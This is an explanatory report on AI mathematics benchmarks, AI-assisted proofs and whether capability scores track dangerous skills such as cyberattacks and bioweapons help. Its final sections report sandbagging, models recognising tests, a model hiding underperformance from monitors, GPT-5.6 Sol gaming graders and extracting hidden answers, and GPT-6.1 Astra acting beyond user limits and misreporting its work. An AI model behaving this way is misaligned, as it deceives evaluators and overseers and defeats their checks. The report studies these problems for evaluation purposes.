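Epoch AI first tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions was to problem 126, which is about the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of n different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán showed that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n, a far stronger result than Erdős had asked for.

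Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which concerns colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was extremely close to needing only two. Astra showed that if every finite part is close enough to needing only two, three colours always suffice for the whole network.

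Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. The table includes these and the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (Erdős–Sós) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

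In 1931, Erdős posed Problem 1, which is to find how small the largest number in a set of positive whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The powers of 2 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

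The $405 disproof came from the benchmark run itself. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and did not count this solution. The correction is imperfect because Astra had paced its work to a budget that appeared larger than it was.

Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run solved two for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 each. Extra spending led to more solutions at a higher cost per solution, although some of the money went on solving the same problems again. Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, all without success.

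Other solutions soon followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, including solutions from outside Epoch AI. OpenAI published many of the solutions in a single release that month. None of the models tested by then had training data from later than June, so none could have learned these solutions in training. For newer models, evaluators can leave out problems solved before the training data ends. That would currently leave 51 problems, and the number will keep falling.

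### Ranking models that mostly score zero

In the benchmark run alone, Astra's lead could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for its true success rate is 0.4% to 10.2%, and a model that solves none of 68 problems could still have a true rate of up to 5.3%.

The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence of Astra's lead. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, each for less than $300, while the other four models each tried once and failed. If all five models were equally good at this problem, the chance that all six successes would be Astra's is 1 in 210. The equivalent chance for problem 126 is 1 in 70. These figures are approximate because the extra runs used different set-ups, but Astra is almost certainly better at these two problems than the other four models as a group.

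The results do not rank those four. Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, but both score zero here. Future models' scores may spread out more, since people and AI systems have already solved 12 problems beyond the five Astra solved.

Points on the benchmark are also not fully independent, so a gain of a few points could reflect a single discovery. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum, and one new idea might solve several of them. Three more concern the number of colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The conjectured answers are 5, 6 and 7, and a proof of any one would disprove the other two.

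### Why announced solutions are weak evidence

The most impressive solutions have come from AI companies' own projects, outside any benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom give five reasons why announcements of these solutions are poor evidence of what AI can do in general. Terence Tao had set out the first four in a lecture.

Companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, described its contents as "a selection of ten results". Companies often leave out the cost too, which can be large. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, many copies of a model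 worked in parallel for three and a half days, at a cost in the millions.

The third reason is that skilled mathematicians may have steered a model towards the solution, and outsiders can't tell how much unless they see the prompts. It also isn't always clear how much of a solution already existed. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the model had found existing solutions. Finally, companies rarely try different models on the same problems, so an announcement cannot show which model is best or when models first became able to solve a problem.

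FrontierMath Erdős addresses four of these concerns by fixing the problems, budget and harness in advance and running every model without human help. Because the problems are open, a model cannot copy a complete solution, though it may still recombine published techniques.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unnamed, unreleased model. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that they form 372 families, each with a main result, its consequences and sometimes an alternative proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives a total of 706 results instead.

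OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which makes this release much more informative than earlier ones. The 372 families amount to about 9% of those problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The rate of claimed full solutions is about 6% of the 4,000 problems. This rate is not comparable with Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős because the problems and budgets were different.

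OpenAI also reported that the results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The average covers only the published results, not the thousands of failures, and at least one of the most important results did not come from the standard procedure.

Outsiders have little evidence about how much humans helped the model, since OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs. Experts will need to read the proofs to judge how much the model took from earlier work. One paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, even though the result astonished specialists. The release does not compare models.

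It is also unclear how many of the proofs are correct. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and warned that some results without Lean proofs might have problems. Repairs are normal in research mathematics, so a few early corrections do little to discredit the rest.

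The best-supported result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians had been able to rule out zeros only when their real parts were within a certain margin of 1 or above it, and that margin shrinks toward nothing as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model ruled out every zero with a real part above 7/8. Someone outside OpenAI has rechecked a Lean version of the proof. The Lean statement of the theorem is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation.

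### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, and the non-profit that develops Lean certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

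Later checks supported the result. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this version and found no errors. He has also started to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language, but his 265-page draft is incomplete. (Alpöge had said that a written proof would exceed 250,000 pages, and later admitted that this was a joke.)

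The proof is almost certainly correct, but by early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, had not decided whether to award one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". A second claimed proof, by Alessandro Maria Masullo, did not use AI. Zvi writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the 940-page manuscript is far from ready.

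The proof is an imperfect measure of Claude's own ability because it has some of the weaknesses on Adamczewski and Bloom's list. Alpöge writes that he chose the approach and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude far outpaced him. He had prepared for this problem since he was a student. The result is good evidence of what an expert and a model can achieve together, but it does not show that the model could have done it alone. Anthropic had earlier described a case in which Claude was asked about the hypothesis and produced only a lesser result, so at least one attempt had failed.

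The episode also shows how badly people can misjudge the difficulty of an open problem for AI. One week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. Tao had suggested 2050 just over a month earlier, 35 days before the announcement. A benchmark-maker who sorts open problems by expected difficulty could make errors just as large.

### The mathematicians' objection

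Many mathematicians object to companies using open problems in this way. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter saying that the companies' goals and those of mathematicians were "severely misaligned". Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their argument that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The medallists feared that companies would establish whether statements are true or false faster than people could learn from the results, and would announce solutions without identifying the new ideas or crediting earlier work.

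They had just seen an example in the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians believe it is correct, but it fills 166 dense pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "the paper doesn't teach us much", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related equations with Alpöge, accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

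OpenAI replied that it wants to help scientists and that it tests models on open problems as part of developing them. In August it had pointed out that its unit-distance result had already inspired further work, and that it was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best models. After the letter, it announced an independent advisory group to help review and share new results, but said the group would not advise on the pace of its mathematical work.

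On 29 September, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, apparently the same one, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models and to publish the model's name and the prompts behind any result. A week later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. It had followed the group's advice on timely publication, Lean proofs and disclosure of computing costs, but it did not name the model and gave few prompts. The Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026).

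The objection is mainly about the effect on mathematics, but it also matters for measurement. A model gets full credit on FrontierMath Erdős for a proof that nobody can learn from, and none for asking a good question, which Adamczewski and Bloom say is often the harder part of research. OpenAI responds better to the charge that the results are useless than to the complaint about pace. The advisory group's request would still allow open problems as a test of publicly available models, but Epoch AI's run of Astra would not have qualified because it took place before the model's release.

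## Whether these scores track dangerous capabilities

Safety researchers worry most about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, help people make biological or chemical weapons, work for long periods without supervision, or plan and deceive well enough to escape human control. FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI tests measure none of these abilities directly. They could still be useful as proxies, but only if models that score high on them also tend to be the dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and similar tests to make high-stakes decisions about releasing models, so a misleading proxy could cause harm.

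### The case for a proxy

Different abilities tend to improve together, because training larger models on more data improves most of them. Ho and colleagues' capability index, for example, closely tracked METR's time horizons.

Cyberattack skills have also grown about as fast as ordinary programming skills. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports its February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. However, similar growth rates are weak evidence that programming scores are a proxy for attack skills, because different models could be leading in each field.

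Mathematics and cyberattacks are also similar in that both can require dozens of steps in the right order, so a model that makes fewer mistakes per step should do better at both.

Mathematics benchmarks have clearer practical advantages. Their problems contain no dangerous information, a program can check the answers, and models have no reason to refuse. Cyber tests are harder to run fairly because refusals can hide what a model can do. To avoid this in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards turned off. Most outside researchers can't get such versions. Some dangers can't be tested directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that nobody can run an experiment to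 see whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI.

### General ability and hazardous knowledge

The best-known study of whether abilities rise together is by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. They wanted to know which safety tests measure something distinct from general capability, and their method has three steps:

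1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety test, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. A correlation of 100% means that they are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

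If a capability score combined only two positively correlated benchmarks, each would have a weight of about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would have a capability score of 1.41. If the correlation between them were 0.6, the capability score would account for 80% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and their capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models.

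To measure hazardous knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on topics that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Because they scored every test so that higher meant safer, a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| Test (chat models) | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
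| WMDP, biology | −87.5% |
| WMDP, cyber security | −86.0% |
| WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% |
| Sycophancy (repeating the answer a user prefers) | −66.8% |
| Seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |

The correlations for hazardous knowledge are very strong. By comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. In 2024, an evaluator who knew a model's general ability could therefore predict its hazardous knowledge quite well without asking it any hazardous questions.

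However, the models varied widely in ability. They ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and scores on almost any two tests of knowledge will correlate across such a range. Safety decisions usually concern the few strongest models, whose abilities are much closer. By the standard formula for a restricted range, a correlation of 0.87 would fall to about 0.40 among models whose general ability varied only a quarter as much. A general score could therefore be good for showing that a small model is harmless but poor for showing which of two leading models is more dangerous.

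The study also measured knowledge of weapons rather than success in making or using them. The sycophancy and power-seeking results describe how models tend to behave, which may have little to do with how well they could deceive someone if they tried.

### One model, three very different scores

More recent results make it possible to compare the same models on puzzles, mathematics and cyberattacks. The most realistic attack test among them is The Last Ones, a simulation that AISI built. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview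 had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to an analysis ARC Prize published on 1 May, and about 75% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, as The Decoder reported. A reader might have inferred from the first score that the model could barely act in an unfamiliar environment, and from the second that it was close to the best in the world.

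The table also includes results for other models. CAISI supplied those for ARC-AGI-2, three tests based on school mathematics competitions, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

| Model | Simulated network attack | CTF challenges | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
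| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 71% | 79% | 0.43% | 96–100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 66% | – | – | 95–99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 48% | – | 1.5% | 96–97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 46% | 63% | 0.50% | 92–95% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 39% | – | – | 96–99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 32% | 46% | – | 96–97% |

ARC-AGI-3 gave no useful warning at this stage. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, although it never completed the attack and averaged 16 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.8 scored higher still, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, but was far behind GPT-5.5 on the CTF challenges. All three ARC-AGI-3 scores were so close to zero that their order means little. The test may give better warning now that scores are spread out, but an evaluator who relied on it in May would have had no sign that GPT-5.5 could take over a network.

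ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* helps to explain the mismatch. ARC Prize staff examined 160 recordings of games and the models' reasoning. The models often noticed what a control did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move how to turn a container and how to dip it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. Models also mistook the games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted moves testing this idea.

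Prior knowledge can mislead a model in a game designed to resemble nothing else, but it is probably a great advantage in a network attack, because people have written a huge amount about breaking into computers and the simulated network uses ordinary software. ARC Prize argues that failures in real work will often look like those in its games. GPT-5.5's success in the simulation is evidence against that claim for attacks on familiar systems, though the claim might still hold for unusual ones. The harness also matters, since the Standard one discarded the models' private reasoning between moves.

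ARC-AGI-2 was a better proxy. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked in the same order on it as on the CTF challenges, with similar gaps between their scores. But three models would rank in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six. DeepSeek's 32% on the CTF challenges is also partly an estimate, because CAISI calculated it from a subset of them.

### Which mathematics scores help

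The school mathematics tests were saturated, so they could not distinguish these models. In the July assessment, all five models scored between 95% and 100% on all three tests, while their CTF scores ranged from 32% to 71%. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a particular prompt, so the wording of the instructions affected them more than the choice of model did. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that May, DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scored 14 points lower on the CTF challenges.

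FrontierMath is much harder, and GPT-5.5 both scored high on it and succeeded in the simulated attack. There is too little evidence to tell how reliable this relationship is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by AISI researchers, includes results on both FrontierMath and The Last Ones, but only GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have results on both. Its FrontierMath sample also has just 12 problems.

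The two tests also set very different limits on how many tokens a model can use. Epoch AI allows 1 million per FrontierMath problem, while AISI allowed up to 100 million per simulated attack. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raised scores on both FrontierMath and cyber tests, and that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. A mathematics score from a short run could therefore fail to reflect some of the capabilities that make a model dangerous in a longer run.

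A model can also recover from mistakes more easily in the attack than in a mathematics problem. If every step had to work the first time, a model would need to be about 96% reliable at each one to complete 32 steps in 30% of its attempts. But the simulated network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm has no penalty, so the model can often try again. In mathematics, an unnoticed error usually makes the final answer wrong. Success in the simulation may therefore depend more on persistence than on error-free reasoning.

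Combining many tests seems more promising than relying on one. CAISI estimates a general capability score from tests in several fields, and in May that score ranked the models in nearly the same order as the CTF challenges did. Part of this agreement is automatic, because cyber tests make up a fifth of the score. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, but closer in cyber security to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The general score therefore understated GLM-5.2's attack skills by about two months of progress.

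The choice of tests still matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included private ones, and on those V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. An evaluator who used DeepSeek's figures to predict how well V4 Pro could carry out cyberattacks would have expected it to match Opus 4.6, but it was well behind.

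### Direct tests of cyber skill have gaps too

Even tests designed for cyber security sometimes rank models differently. GPT-5.5 scored about 5 points higher than Mythos Preview on the CTF challenges, a difference that chance could easily explain. Mythos Preview led by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it can exploit each one.

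Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). This shows an unusually large jump in cyber skill, but a general score might have jumped too. Showing that a general score would have missed it would require comparing the jumps in the cyber and general scores for the same model.

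Most of the 15 tests measure how well a model exploits a weakness that somebody has already found. An attacker also has to find one, and Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code. It looked instead at the number of serious software weaknesses disclosed by 21 organisations. That number exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The increase may be due to the model, but it may also be due to the credits, worth up to $100 million, that Anthropic had offered for the work. In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

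The easier cyber tests are also saturating. AISI has a set of shorter tasks, six of which it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations because it expects undefended networks to become too easy to tell the best models apart. Neither model's success shows that it could break into a well-defended company.

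### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

A puzzle score understated how dangerous GPT-5.5 was in cyber security, but written tests may overstate how dangerous models are in biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set a warning threshold that combined hazardous knowledge, biological reasoning and refusal of harmful requests. Its threshold for knowledge was the experts' score of 60.5% on WMDP's biology questions. Most of the models it tested in 2025 exceeded the overall threshold. The paper acknowledges that multiple-choice questions are a poor imitation of a real threat, and that it used benchmarks as a proxy because there were no comprehensive studies of how much AI helps people in practice.

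In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices. The models did well on written biology tests, but giving novices access to the models did not significantly improve their results on the main laboratory measure. A novice who has read a correct procedure may still lack the practical skill to carry it out, and may not recognise when an experiment has gone wrong or know what to ask.

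This is good evidence against treating a high written score as proof that a model gives novices a large advantage, but it does not show that the models gave no advantage. A trial with 153 people in two groups can miss a substantial effect, especially if few people succeed. For example, if the groups were the same size and 10% of the comparison group succeeded, about 22% of the group with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial is also weak evidence about people with laboratory training, who might gain more from the same advice.

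The trial used models from mid-2025, and later models score much higher on most benchmarks. The result may not hold for these newer models. Only another trial could settle this, because written scores in the first one were a poor guide to laboratory success, and higher benchmark scores are therefore not enough to tell.

### What developers' safety frameworks measure

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes an early version of Google DeepMind's framework. Its critical capability levels are "thresholds at which models may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation". One level concerns a model that can obtain the resources to run more copies of itself, and others concern fully automated cyberattacks and a major acceleration of AI research.

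These thresholds describe harmful things a model might do or help with, so developers have to turn them into tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains how. The developer first works out how someone could cause the harm and which parts would need the model's help. It then chooses proxy tasks that should give strong evidence about those parts, such as written questions graded by a person, tasks that a model performs on its own, or trials in which people attempt something difficult with AI help. Scoring partial progress on these tasks can show that a model is approaching the threshold.

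Even these proxies can be only loosely related to the harm. The paper's example for biological weapons is whether a model helps amateurs pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the test result can be a poor guide to what the same people could do in a laboratory. But the test questions are at least about the relevant subject, unlike mathematics problems.

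Some frameworks use simple tests to decide when to run more demanding ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's two-stage procedure. For biology, the company first uses public benchmarks such as LAB-Bench and WMDP, then compares the model's knowledge of biological weapons with that of experts. For cyberattacks, it starts with Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, then tests whether the model can break into secured targets in a safe environment. The review gave the company only 10% for how well it quantified its thresholds.

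This company's preliminary tests don't include mathematics or puzzles, and there is little reason to add them. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, is also cheap to run and tests skills much closer to the dangerous capabilities. The best models have nearly saturated it, but that matters less for a preliminary test than for a ranking. If every leading model passes, the developer has to give them all the full test.

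A preliminary test fails if a dangerous model scores too low to trigger the full test, as GPT-5.5 would have on ARC-AGI-3. False alarms waste money but are less serious. Cognizant's small puzzle-solving network would have caused one on ARC-AGI-1.

General scores could be more useful for deciding when to test again. A large jump on a broad index would be a good reason to repeat the cyber and biology tests, even if nobody knew which abilities had improved. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits would go further by using a general measure to decide when development should stop. For either purpose, developers would need to measure new versions of existing models as well as new models. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

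## What a capability score misses: untapped ability, cheating and disposition

A test of the right skill can still mislead a safety assessment. The model may be able to do more than it did in the test, or it may have cheated. Even an accurate score reveals little about propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Why a high score proves more than a low one

A model that solves a hard new problem has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been held back by a poor prompt, too small a token limit or an unsuitable harness. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort. A score earned without cheating is therefore a lower limit on a model's ability.

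Passing a test can be much stronger evidence than failing it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a dangerous task. A capable model would pass their test 60% of the time, and an incapable one would pass 2% of the time because of luck or a fault in the test. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises from 30% to 93%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 15%.

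Better elicitation makes a failure more informative. If a capable model would pass 95% of the time, a failure would reduce the chance that the tested model is capable to about 2%. Showing that a model can't do something therefore takes much more work than showing that it can.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. At extra-high reasoning effort, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures count only what the models wrote down, so the models may have recognised tests more often.

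Recognising a test does little to help a model solve a mathematics problem, so recognition is more likely to lower a mathematics score than to raise it. In a test of behaviour, though, a model that recognises the test can behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Astra so often recognised the tests.

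A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study in which a model did worse on mathematics questions when a high score would have prevented its deployment. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that it needed to underperform.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model did so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can hide its ability, but they don't establish that it does so by choice.

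On a multiple-choice test, a model's answers may reveal that it is deliberately underperforming. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to detect faked memory problems. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing at random should get about 25 right and has less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them.

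When told to underperform, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always chooses C will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers and guesses. The method is also useless for FrontierMath, whose rule against guessable answers means that blind guessing scores about zero, so a sandbagging model can't score noticeably below chance.

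A model probably has less reason to sandbag on mathematics than on tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers don't restrict models for being good at mathematics. Mathematics scores could therefore serve as a rough check for sandbagging on those tests. If a model can solve long research problems in mathematics but does surprisingly badly at cyber tasks, evaluators should examine its cyber attempts more closely. The mismatch would not prove sandbagging, since mathematics and cyber skills don't always rise together.

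### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR gives it software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve of this form to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because P is 50% when t equals h. A model with a horizon of 11 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 11 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also distinguishes this from the model being able to run for 11 hours.

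When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

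The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how a few attempts can have such a large effect. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 10 hours. If half of the failures on the 16-hour tasks were cheating attempts and the evaluator counted them as successes, the success rate on those tasks would rise to 70% and the horizon to about 91 hours. The curve would no longer fall to 50% within the range of the test, so the estimate would depend on extending it far beyond the longest task.

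METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, and produces a horizon far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

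All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because any it missed counts as honest success in every row of the table. METR thinks the rate of cheating can depend on the test's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks as well as on the model.

METR instead judged what Sol could do from the long-term trend and from Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared. This evidence suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

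Mathematics tests offer fewer opportunities for this kind of cheating. An open problem has no stored answer to copy, and Lean checks every step of a proof. FrontierMath's main tiers do have stored answers, so preventing cheating there depends on keeping the model's submitted code from accessing them.

### Ability and behaviour can move apart

A model that cheats shows a tendency to cheat as well as the skill to do it. Two models might be equally able to extract a hidden answer, but only one might do it.

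The effect of propensity became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

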